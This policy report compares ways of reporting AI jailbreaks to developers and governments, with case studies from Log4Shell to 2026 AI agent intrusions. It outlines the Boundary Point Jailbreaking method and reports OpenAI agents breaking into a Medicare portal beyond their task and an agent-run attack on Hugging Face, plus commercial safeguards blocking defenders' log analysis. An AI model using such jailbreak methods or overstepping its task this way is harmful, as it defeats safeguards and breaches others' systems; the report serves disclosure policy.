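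The Forum is most useful when a technique might work on several companies' models, because each member can test its own model and fix it if necessary. It is harder for other members to test Claude, because Anthropic's usage policy forbids unauthorised attempts to get past its restrictions. So although the Forum gives a finder quick access to people who understand jailbreaks, they aren't well placed to settle a dispute about another member's product. They also compete with that member, and a finder might reasonably hesitate to give OpenAI and Google working instructions for breaking Claude.

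The agreement also doesn't cover every developer. SpaceXAI and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, aren't members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for public information about how much the members use the agreement. Without that information, outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works.

### CERT/CC and CISA

Software security has had neutral coordinators for decades. The best known, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. It contacts the affected companies, helps them agree on a fix and publishes an advisory, usually 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. If a developer doesn't respond, the finder can put pressure on it through CERT/CC instead of publishing alone.

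The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) uses its *Vulnerability Reporting Form* to ask for the product's name and version, a technical description, the conditions an attacker needs and, if possible, a demonstration. The finder can use a pseudonym. CERT/CC passes contact details to the product's maker unless the finder objects, but keeps the comments in one box private.

CERT/CC also has a team for AI flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports now reach it through FLARE-AI, the reporting system introduced in the paper of the same name. A finder fills in one form and chooses who should receive the resulting report. When a report reaches VINCE, CERT/CC's case-handling platform, its analysts and the AI team review it. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They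 can also give the flaw a number in the public catalogue that security teams worldwide use.

*FLARE-AI* surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, and its results show why a single form would help. Only three let the finder stay anonymous, and eight share reports or coordinate with other organisations. The number of questions ranged from seven on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, which catalogues attacks on AI. Most forms recorded little more than the model's name, although developers said they also need the version and how the finder accessed it. The access route is essential for a cloud provider because the same model may have different filters on different platforms.

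FLARE-AI was released as an early version on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that it could deliver reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to take them. A finder can also download the finished report and send it privately, without the system storing a copy. This may suit a company that wants the standard format but not the extra recipients.

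CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, sponsors CERT/CC's work and runs a disclosure programme of its own. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* has five steps, from collecting a report to publishing it. CISA aims to disclose at the same time as the finder and the product's maker. Until recently both organisations took reports through VINCE. CISA scheduled a replacement called VINCE-NT for 17 September 2026, and CERT/CC tells finders to use it for any report they want CISA to act on after 17 November.

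CISA's legal authority may not cover jailbreaks. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a power to receive information about vulnerabilities "relating to critical infrastructure". The law defines a vulnerability as something that could help defeat a "security control", and it is unclear, as it is under the 2015 information-sharing act, whether a safety classifier counts as one. CISA could still read a voluntary report and then issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies about their own systems, but it has no general power to make a company like Anthropic change or withdraw a model.

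### The clearinghouse in the June executive order

The newest channel came from an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed nine days before Jassy's call. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. He was to consult the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The section gives the Commerce Department no role, even though CAISI is part of that department.

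The clearinghouse did not exist when Jassy spoke to Bessent, although the order had just made Bessent responsible for setting it up. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. Officials declined to name the companies taking part. A month later, CISA released the software that supports it. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, the software checks incoming reports and removes duplicates, and reports that meet the requirements become cases in VINCE.

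The clearinghouse is running, but neither the order nor CISA's description of it includes weaknesses in AI models themselves. The order refers only to "software vulnerabilities", and CISA says the clearinghouse processes "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", meaning reports of flaws that people have found with AI's help. Models like Mythos 5 can find flaws in other software so quickly that its maintainers struggle to keep up. Gold Eagle is supposed to sort these discoveries and get the worst flaws repaired.

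Amazon's report contained no new flaw in real software, so the clearinghouse had nothing to send to anyone. If the jailbroken model had discovered a new flaw in a bank's software, that flaw would have belonged in Gold Eagle and the jailbreak still with Anthropic. A finder in that position should probably write two reports, because the people who repair the bank's software don't need to know how to get past Fable's classifier.

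A jailbreak report might still reach some of the same analysts, because FLARE-AI also sends reports to VINCE. Anthropic listed its promise to take part in the clearinghouse among its commitments to share information about safeguards, so it may expect the clearinghouse's scope to grow.

Security specialists doubt that Gold Eagle can handle even the work it already has. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris says that CERT/CC lacks the funding for enough analysts, and reports could wait for weeks or months, according to the article. She also thinks the Treasury lacks the relationships it needs with researchers and software makers. Alex Stamos would prefer to rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given the job. Moussouris still sees value in a service that checks findings, removes duplicates and sends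 fixes to everyone affected, provided the government runs it well.

Confidentiality is another worry. Moussouris points out that a database of unrepaired flaws is an obvious target for foreign intelligence services and criminals. Jailbreaks would make it more attractive, since a thief could try each one immediately on a model that anyone can rent. Companies also don't know what legal protection they would get. In *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, told GovCIO Media & Research that there was little detail on this and that companies might hesitate to report unfixed flaws. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, suggests that the terms for joining Gold Eagle could provide some protection if the 2015 act does not.

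### CAISI

CAISI is the US body best equipped to judge a report like Amazon's. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to their models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI.

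On that description, CAISI was the natural place to take the Fable 5 finding if Amazon wanted an official to assess it. CAISI can repeat an attack and compare the result with other models' output. It tested two versions of Fable 5's safeguards within three weeks of the directive.

However, these agreements are between the government and developers, and they don't give a third company a procedure for reporting on another company's model. The June order doesn't provide one either. Section 3 directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The Federal Register text requires confidentiality and intellectual property protection for that access. A cloud provider could become a trusted partner, but the framework has no provision for what a partner should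 do with a flaw it finds.

CAISI can't order a developer to do anything. But it belongs to the department that issued the June directive, so a finder who wants only a technical opinion can't be sure that the report won't lead to further government action. Developers may be less willing to cooperate with CAISI for the same reason, although Anthropic responded to the shutdown by offering CAISI and other agencies more access, and its own technical staff to work with government testers.

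### The UK institute and the EU AI Office

The UK AI Security Institute also has strong testers, who quickly jailbroke GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. It is a research body within the British government and has no power to restrict a model. A British opinion could be useful to an American provider that distrusts the politics in Washington around a particular developer. But sending a foreign government the details of an unfixed flaw might anger American officials and could break the provider's contract with the developer.

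The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. It is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

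The Act also gives "downstream providers", companies that build AI systems using someone else's model, a formal right to complain. Amazon might qualify if it had built a product on Claude, but selling access to Claude is probably not enough. The complaint has to give reasons for thinking the developer has broken the Act. A single jailbreak would not prove this, since the Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks, not to build safeguards that nobody can bypass. The procedure is better suited to dealing with a developer that repeatedly ignores serious reports than to getting one bypass fixed within a week.

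### Two proposals for a proper intake desk

CNAS blames the confusion in June partly on the lack of a standing process, and proposes that CAISI and the NSA run one together. They would receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on models from across the industry, judge its severity, share the result within the government and authorise public disclosure. Officials would choose a response in proportion to the risk. They might seek only a patch for a mild jailbreak, but could seek identity checks on users or the withdrawal of the model for a worse one. They could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

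Such a desk could have run the harder tests that neither Amazon nor Anthropic has published. Amazon could also have sent the report there without involving a cabinet secretary.

The CNAS proposal sets no deadline for any step, so officials could still feel they had to act before the tests were finished. It also doesn't explain what "authorize" would mean for a private finder who wants to publish, and a government veto could violate the First Amendment. The choice of the NSA might also cause trouble. The NSA has the expertise, but the Washington Post reported that the agency was pushing for emergency export controls on Anthropic before the release, so Anthropic would have had reason to doubt its neutrality.

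In AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent organisation handle reports instead. It would take them all year, grade them on one public scale, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Everyone would keep the finding confidential for a limited period while the developers fixed the flaw. The finder would no longer have to decide whether to tell officials. But officials who wanted to act immediately would learn of the flaw before the developer could fix it, which is roughly what happened in June.

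### Publication

Publishing the full technique makes it available to everyone, including attackers, and can't be undone. It also lets outside experts check the claim and puts pressure on a developer that has ignored private reports. For a dangerous jailbreak with no fix, the risks outweigh these benefits. In June, the essential wording became public within days, although Amazon had published nothing.

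A finder can publish a result without giving the full technique, as Microsoft did in its catalogue warnings about Grok. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that researchers should be able to describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or a fair waiting period has ended, while keeping the full prompts and harmful answers private. A cloud provider has particular reason to consider a limited warning because its customers may be relying on the model.

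Some evidence is illegal to publish or even to keep, such as child sexual abuse material that a tester gets a model to produce. Only one of the 12 systems in the *FLARE-AI* survey gave finders guidance on such material.

### Where coordinated disclosure fits AI models badly

Coordinated disclosure works best when a flaw has a definite fix. The maker writes a patch, customers install it, and the finder can then publish fairly safely. A jailbreak often has no such fix, because an attacker may find other wording that a new classifier misses. Anthropic acknowledges this in its severity scale, which lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's rating if it exploits a fundamental capability of the model that would take a long time to patch.

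The problem is worse when the finding is a method for producing jailbreaks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute developed one called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. According to CNAS, the attacker begins with many forbidden requests, all of which the model refuses, so the attacker can't tell which came close to succeeding. Adding random distortions to the text gets some of them through, and the share that succeeds serves as a score. The attacker then gradually removes the distortion while improving the rest of the prompt to keep the score high, until undistorted requests get through too. If the developer blocks the resulting prompt, an attacker can run the search again. A 45-day deadline makes sense for the prompt, but the method may still work when the deadline passes.

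One technique may also work on several developers' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four advanced models it tested. Telling one developer does little to protect users of the other models, and if that developer describes its fix publicly, attackers may try the same technique on those models. Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each company separately. CERT/CC has long handled the same kind of problem in ordinary software, where many products can share a faulty component and analysts can often work out which products contain it. With a jailbreak, someone has to test each model to see whether it is affected, which the developers' terms may forbid.

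Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 specialists. The paper proposes standard reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection for good-faith testers, and a shared system for sending a report to everyone affected. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build the standard report and part of the shared system. The legal protection depends on each developer, and progress on it has been uneven, as the differences between Anthropic's own programmes show.

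A hosted model can be protected faster than ordinary software because the developer controls the running copies, directly or through a cloud provider. The developer can tighten a classifier or switch the model off without waiting for customers to install an update, so the weakness doesn't need to stay secret for long after the fix. But if the weakness is in a model that anyone can download, such as Kimi K2.7, people can keep using copies without the fix for as long as they want.

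A company's ability to act at once also changes what people expect of it before there is a fix. The maker of an operating system couldn't withdraw it from every computer within 90 minutes, so nobody would ask it to. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 that quickly, and according to its own side, officials asked it to. Coordinated disclosure has deadlines for repairing and publishing a flaw, but no settled rule for when a company should suspend a product in the meantime.

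AI developers face similar choices when they find flaws in other companies' software. OpenAI's 2025 policy for such flaws commits it to contacting the maker privately first and deliberately leaves the timetable flexible. Under its own policy, Anthropic may allow more time when a patch is unusually hard to deploy, uses a shorter timetable when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, and generally has a human researcher confirm a finding before reporting it. The distinction between flaws that attackers are using and flaws that only researchers have demonstrated would be easy to apply to jailbreaks of a rival's model, though neither policy was written for them.

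### The channels compared

The speeds below are estimates where an organisation has set no deadline.

| Channel | Who receives the report | Can they reproduce the finding? | What can they order? | Confidentiality | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its security and safeguards staff | Yes | Any change to its own model, including withdrawal | Varies from agreed publication to an indefinite non-disclosure agreement | Hours for a suspension, days or weeks for a new classifier |
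| Frontier Model Forum | Other member companies | Yes, on their own models | Changes to their own models only | Shared among competitors | Potentially days |
| CERT/CC | Analysts, then the affected companies | Sometimes | Nothing | Private at first, normally public after 45 days | Weeks or months |
| CISA | Federal cybersecurity staff, then the affected companies | Sometimes | Action by civilian federal agencies on their own systems | Private until joint disclosure | Weeks or months |
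| Gold Eagle clearinghouse | Government and industry engineers | Yes for software flaws, but jailbreaks are outside its stated purpose | Nothing | Legal protection is uncertain | Possibly weeks or months |
| CAISI | Commerce Department testers | Yes | Nothing itself, but its department can restrict exports | Other agencies may learn of it | Days or weeks |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government researchers | Yes | Nothing | Depends on the arrangement with the finder | Days or weeks |
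| EU AI Office | European Commission officials | Yes, or through appointed experts | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | The AI Act protects trade secrets | Probably months |
| CAISI and NSA desk (CNAS proposal) | Government testers | Yes, including variants and other models | Not specified | Officials would control disclosure | No deadline proposed |
| Publication | Everyone, including attackers | Anyone with access to the model | Nothing | None | Immediate |

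## What happened in other cases when governments were told early, late or not first?

Amazon told US officials about its Fable 5 finding within about two days of the model's release, which is unusually fast. Alibaba and Intel both didn't tell their governments about serious flaws while engineers were fixing them, and officials in Beijing and Washington objected afterwards. More recently, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and an Australian government agency. Hugging Face went to the police within days, but the agency heard nothing for almost three months.

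### Log4Shell and China's two-day rule

Log4j is free software that other programs use to keep a record of what they do. The Apache Software Foundation, a US non-profit, maintains it, and a huge number of companies have built it into their products. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, told Apache about a flaw in Log4j, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. The flaw, later called Log4Shell, let an attacker take complete control of a vulnerable computer.

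Apache released a fix for the flaw on 6 December. An anonymous blogger leaked the flaw on 8 December, according to CPO Magazine. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology learned of it from a third party the next day, 15 days after Apache did. SecurityWeek reported that criminals and state-sponsored groups exploited the flaw, probably starting before the fix came out.

Later that month the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, The Hacker News (2021) reported. The two had used the partnership to share information about cyber threats. The ministry complained that the company had not reported the flaw promptly or supported the ministry's work effectively. Alibaba Cloud replied that it had not realised at first how severe the flaw was and had not shared the information in time, according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

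Chen followed the standards of coordinated disclosure. He told the maintainers privately, and they had a fix ready two days before the leak. His employer lost the partnership because the ministry also wanted to be told.

China's rule on flaws in network products had taken effect in September 2021. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it required companies to report a flaw to the manufacturer immediately and to the Chinese authorities within two days. The rule also forbids anyone to share details of an unpublished flaw with foreign organisations, except the product's maker, so Chen was free to tell Apache.

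The South China Morning Post described the reporting duty more narrowly, as covering flaws in a company's own software. On that reading, the rule did not clearly apply to Alibaba Cloud, which had found the flaw in Apache's software, much as Amazon found one in Anthropic's model. Alibaba might still have had a duty to report if its own products contained Log4j. The ministry didn't need to settle this, because it withdrew a partnership instead of imposing a fine. A cloud provider that depends on government goodwill or contracts can suffer for its reporting decisions even if it has broken no rule.

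The best public evidence of what the Chinese state does with the reports comes from *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. They traced how the ministry that receives the reports shares them with other official bodies, and found that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, can get them. Microsoft wrote in its *Digital Defense Report 2022* that hacking groups based in China had used more previously unknown flaws in the year after the rule took effect, and that the rule was a likely reason.

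Neither work traces a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. Chinese hackers may also have become more skilled, or Microsoft may have become better at spotting them. Still, an intelligence service that runs hacking operations has access to descriptions of flaws that may have no fix yet, so a company reporting to the ministry can't assume that only defenders will read them.

### Meltdown and Spectre

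Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in processor design that can let one program read another's data. They especially worried cloud providers, because several customers' programs often share one processor. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, told the chip companies Intel, AMD and ARM about the flaws in June 2017 and gave the companies 90 days to fix them, according to MacRumors (2018). The flaws stayed private for longer than that, about six months.

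Intel told US-CERT, the federal team that issued national warnings about cyber threats, about the Meltdown and Spectre chip flaws on 3 January 2018, after The Register, a technology news site, had published a story about them. Nellis (2018) reports in *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public* that current and former officials were concerned that the government had not known earlier, because the flaws could have national security implications.

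The House Energy and Commerce Committee took up the complaint on 24 January, asking Intel, Apple, Amazon, AMD, ARM, Google and Microsoft to explain how they had handled the disclosure, according to SC Magazine's *Intel tells committee it followed industry standards with Spectre/Meltdown reveal*.

A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had warned some Chinese companies, including Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. At a Senate hearing that July, Senator Bill Nelson said it was highly likely that the Chinese government had known about the flaws as a result. Nobody has shown publicly that Lenovo or Alibaba passed the information on.

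Intel defended its handling of the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in a letter to the House committee. It said it had seen no sign that malicious hackers were exploiting them. Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities* reports that Intel had told only companies that could help it protect users, and that it considered this standard industry practice. Intel had not analysed the risk to critical infrastructure because it did not think the flaws affected industrial control systems. Alphabet, Google's parent company, wrote that it had left it to the chipmakers to decide whether to tell officials.

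Intel's point about exploitation is weaker than it sounds, because attacks could have happened without Intel seeing any sign of them. The researchers who found Meltdown and Spectre warned that an attack would probably leave no trace in ordinary logs. The appeal to standard practice also doesn't answer the officials, who were objecting to that practice.

Intel had a better reason for telling only companies that could help. US-CERT could not redesign a processor, and every additional recipient made a leak more likely. But people who can't repair a flaw may still need time to prepare for it. CERT/CC first recommended replacing the affected processors, then soon changed this to the more practical advice of installing updates.

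Intel had to answer Congress's questions but, unlike Alibaba, faced no government penalty for the delay.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and data. In July 2026 an intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of the company's computers run the intruder's code. The intruder then collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says an autonomous AI agent system ran the whole attack, taking thousands of actions.

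Hugging Face said it had reported the incident to law enforcement agencies, but didn't say which ones or when. It had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so it must have reported it within days. After a 2024 breach, Hugging Face said it had told data protection authorities as well, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. It didn't mention those authorities in its 2026 disclosure, perhaps because it was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer's data.

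At that point Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the attack, or whether it was a jailbroken commercial model or one that anyone can download. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models were involved (Fortune, 2026). The police therefore had a report at least five days before the public learned who was responsible. Hugging Face would have gained very little by waiting for that answer, because it already knew that an intruder had broken in and which systems were affected.

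Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes the reaction in Washington two days after OpenAI's post. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation. Two members of the House proposed a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that had escaped its developer's control. Six others proposed mandatory security audits for the most powerful models.

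This response was much milder than the one to Amazon's finding in June, even though OpenAI's models had broken into a real company and Amazon's researchers had only tested sample code. But OpenAI's agents had escaped from an internal test, while Fable 5 was on sale to anyone, and the administration had also been arguing with Anthropic for months. Even so, the comparison suggests that the severity of a finding doesn't reliably predict how a government will respond.

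Hugging Face also had trouble investigating. It first gave the attack records to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. Moussouris had warned in June that stricter safeguards on Fable 5 would hurt defenders in roughly this way.

### Services Australia

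OpenAI had another intrusion to report, which its agents had carried out weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. During internal training in June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had trouble finding them, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's national health insurance system. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, learned of this only in September.

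Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament:

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing old training and test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
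| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the portal has the flaw |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of the incident |

OpenAI missed the intrusion for almost two months and then took about four weeks to report it. The government caused some of the remaining delay, because news of the email took nine days to get from Services Australia to the Prime Minister's office. But OpenAI had chosen a slow route even though it had access to much more senior people. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which republishes other outlets' reporting. It is unclear whether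 they discussed the incident.

The email's wording may have contributed to the delay. OpenAI was reporting an intrusion by its own agent, but the email described a "security vulnerability" that a model had "identified", as an outside researcher might. Although it disclosed that the model had used the flaw to read files and create one, and offered a briefing, a busy reader could easily have mistaken it for a routine vulnerability report.

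The email also seems to have been wrong about credentials, meaning passwords or keys. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any. Its later public statement, covered at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Unless OpenAI meant different things by the word, the first information Services Australia received would have given it no reason to change its credentials. Both accounts agree that the model had not reached individual patients' records.

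The same review found that OpenAI's models had been active on the websites of three other Australian public bodies. At Victoria's health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics. At the national health statistics institute, they tried and failed to get past access controls.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the Medicare incident public in late September. He called it unacceptable and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to tell the government, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). He also said an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026).

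On 6 October a parliamentary committee on AI questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, after Altman declined to appear. Kwon apologised and told the committee that the company's response was "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said OpenAI had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". He promised immediate notice of any future breach and supported compulsory reporting. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same committee that his company would have told the government within days. Orr was commenting on a rival's mistake, and his claim was untested because Anthropic had found no breach of an Australian government website.

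On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident, but did not publish the review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one recommendation, to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this does not create a duty to report. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, but it has not said how long companies would have. HeadTopics reports that companies that come forward in time can expect some protection from penalties.

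OpenAI itself will probably not be punished. The Australian Federal Police said they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Should governments hold details of unfixed flaws?

Many security specialists don't want companies to tell governments about flaws before a fix exists, because a good description of an unfixed flaw also helps attackers. A government that collects these descriptions might use them for spying, or have them stolen.

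In October 2023, more than 50 specialists signed an open letter about a draft of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which set a 24-hour deadline for reporting software flaws, even those that had no fix. They warned that dozens of agencies would gain access to a running list of vulnerable software, which would tempt spies and criminals. The EU kept the deadline in the final law. Moussouris has the same worry about Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse.

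Governments have kept software flaws secret and have also lost control of them. The US National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years without telling Microsoft. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and in May criminals or state hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers worldwide, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, so the victims were mostly people who hadn't installed it or were using old versions of Windows.

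The agency had found that flaw itself, so WannaCry isn't an example of a government misusing a company's report. But a reported flaw would be just as useful to an intelligence agency and just as dangerous if it leaked. The Atlantic Council's findings about China make this concern more concrete.

But governments have reason to want early notice. They run hospitals, tax systems and armies on the same products as everyone else. Before a fix exists, their security staff can find out which systems use the faulty software, disconnect the most exposed ones and watch for signs of an attack. Officials made a version of this argument after Meltdown and Spectre, and the mistaken early advice to replace processors supports it.

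The argument for telling a government early is strongest when the flaw is in its own system. Services Australia's testers confirmed on 15 September that the hole in the Medicare portal was still there, so it had apparently been open to anyone who found it since at least June. Telling the agency sooner would have barely increased the risk of a leak, because only the agency could close the hole.

A finder can reduce the danger by sending a warning without the details needed to exploit the flaw. Alibaba could have told the ministry that Log4j had a severe flaw and that Apache was working on a fix, so that Chinese companies could start checking where they used it. But Log4j's code is public, and a skilled intelligence agency might have found the flaw once it knew where to look. This kind of warning is safer when it narrows the search less.

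### How far do these cases apply to Fable 5?

Amazon found a weakness in a model that Anthropic controlled, so officials' only quick remedy was to make Anthropic act. By contrast, a security team that hears about Log4Shell can look for Log4j on its own computers, and Services Australia learned from OpenAI's email which server was vulnerable. Officials who received Amazon's report could strengthen government systems against AI-assisted hacking in general, but learning one way around Fable's safeguards wouldn't help them work out which systems to fix.

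Amazon also had no intrusion to report. Hugging Face and Services Australia were victims who needed help or information, regardless of anyone's view of the model involved. Nobody has identified a victim of the Fable 5 bypass.

By Intel's reasoning, Amazon should have told Anthropic and perhaps other developers, and told the government only if it saw signs of an attack. But attackers may already be using a flaw that its finder thinks is secret, as they probably were with Log4Shell. Companies that host a model can check for this more easily than Intel could, because they can often search customers' stored prompts. In this case the search would have been difficult because the wording of the request was so ordinary.

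The worry about governments storing descriptions of flaws applies less to Fable 5 than to Log4j. Log4j users had to update their own copies and were vulnerable until they did, whereas Anthropic could protect every Fable 5 customer at once. After that, a stolen description of Amazon's technique would lose most of its value.

The governments also acted against different companies. China penalised Alibaba, which had found the flaw and told the maintainers. The US order applied to Anthropic, which had made the model, and Amazon lost little except a few weeks of selling it. A Chinese cloud provider now has a strong reason to tell the ministry at once. An American one has less to lose by going to officials early, particularly if the developer is also a competitor.

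Kwon's lesson about reporting with partial information applies well to Services Australia, which could examine its own server and confirmed the flaw two working days after its staff saw the email. The Treasury had no comparable way to check what Jassy said about Fable 5. CAISI's testers could have checked it, but the government issued its order about a day after the call.

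## What do private contacts with officials change?

Jassy told Bessent about the Fable 5 jailbreak through an informal contact, meaning a call, meeting or message to an official outside any set reporting procedure. This can be a much faster way to reach someone with the power to act than reporting to a testing body. But the official may have no way to check the claim, and the developer may not learn what the official heard until the government has made its decision. It also matters who makes the contact. Jassy's company, Amazon, was at once Anthropic's investor, host, customer and competitor.

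### How a call differs from a report

The table compares Jassy's calls with an ordinary report to CERT/CC, the long-established coordinator for software flaws.

| | Report to CERT/CC | Jassy's calls on 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears it first | Analysts who assess flaws for a living | White House officials on a call about another subject, then the Treasury Secretary |
| In what words | Written answers to fixed questions | An executive's spoken summary of his researchers' work |
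| With what evidence | A technical description and, if possible, a demonstration | A report that Amazon shared with officials, though nobody has said who read it or when |
| What record exists | The form and a case file | None that anyone has published |
| When the developer can answer | Normally in the 45 days before publication | On Friday, when officials already wanted the models withdrawn |

Besides calling officials, Amazon shared a report with them on Thursday night, according to Axios. GeekWire also says Amazon shared its findings. But neither Amazon nor the administration has said whether Bessent read the report, or whether Lutnick read it before he sent the order. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence the next day.

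Someone at the Treasury may have taken notes, since US agencies have to document their decisions. A member of the public could request those notes under the Freedom of Information Act, but the government can withhold classified material, business secrets and internal deliberations, which would probably cover most of the notes. Lobbying disclosures wouldn't help much either, because companies report which agencies their lobbyists contacted and on what subjects, and a chief executive who makes an occasional call generally doesn't count as a lobbyist.

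Officials probably had no legal duty to hear from Anthropic first. The Administrative Procedure Act normally sets rules for agency notice, public comment and court review. If the government relied on the Export Control Reform Act, as Just Security thought most likely, those rules mostly didn't apply, because Congress exempted decisions made under that act.

### What became of Jassy's message

Jassy reportedly warned Bessent about all the most advanced models, but the order covered only one developer's. Accounts of the call differ, so Bessent may not have heard the wider concern. The two people who described the call to Herrera and Nolan were familiar with Amazon. Axios describes Jassy as worried about Mythos and Fable, and doesn't mention other companies' models.

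People close to Amazon have a reason to emphasise the wider concern, since it makes Jassy look less like an executive singling out one supplier. But they may also be right. Bessent was already dealing with Mythos and could easily have passed on only the part of the conversation that concerned it. Or officials may have understood Jassy and decided that only Anthropic's models were powerful enough to need controls, which is what one of them told Axios. Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown* reports that a US official similarly told The Information, a technology news site, that other AI companies were unlikely to face such restrictions. A written note from Jassy would have shown what he asked officials to worry about.

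Accounts also differ in how alarming they make the technical finding sound. Axios's sources said Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos that posed a national security threat, while FOX Business reported access to the model's full cyber abilities. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, was much calmer. In comments to the Wall Street Journal quoted by GeekWire, he said Amazon's report showed that Fable could find bugs in at least four programs, but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

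These press accounts don't prove that Bessent heard an exaggerated version. But an official who believed the FOX Business version would have had good reason to act that day, while one who believed Morris would have had time to order tests.

### Why a government might want the call anyway

A private call is sometimes the right way to warn a government, mainly because it is fast. If criminals had been using the jailbreak to break into banks, a report to CERT/CC might have sat in a queue for days, while Bessent could have alerted the banks within hours. OpenAI's email to a public inbox in Australia shows how slow the alternative can be.

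A cabinet secretary can also get several agencies to work on a problem, which a testing body usually can't. The Treasury is an unusual place to report a jailbreak, but Bessent was already in charge of the response to Mythos.

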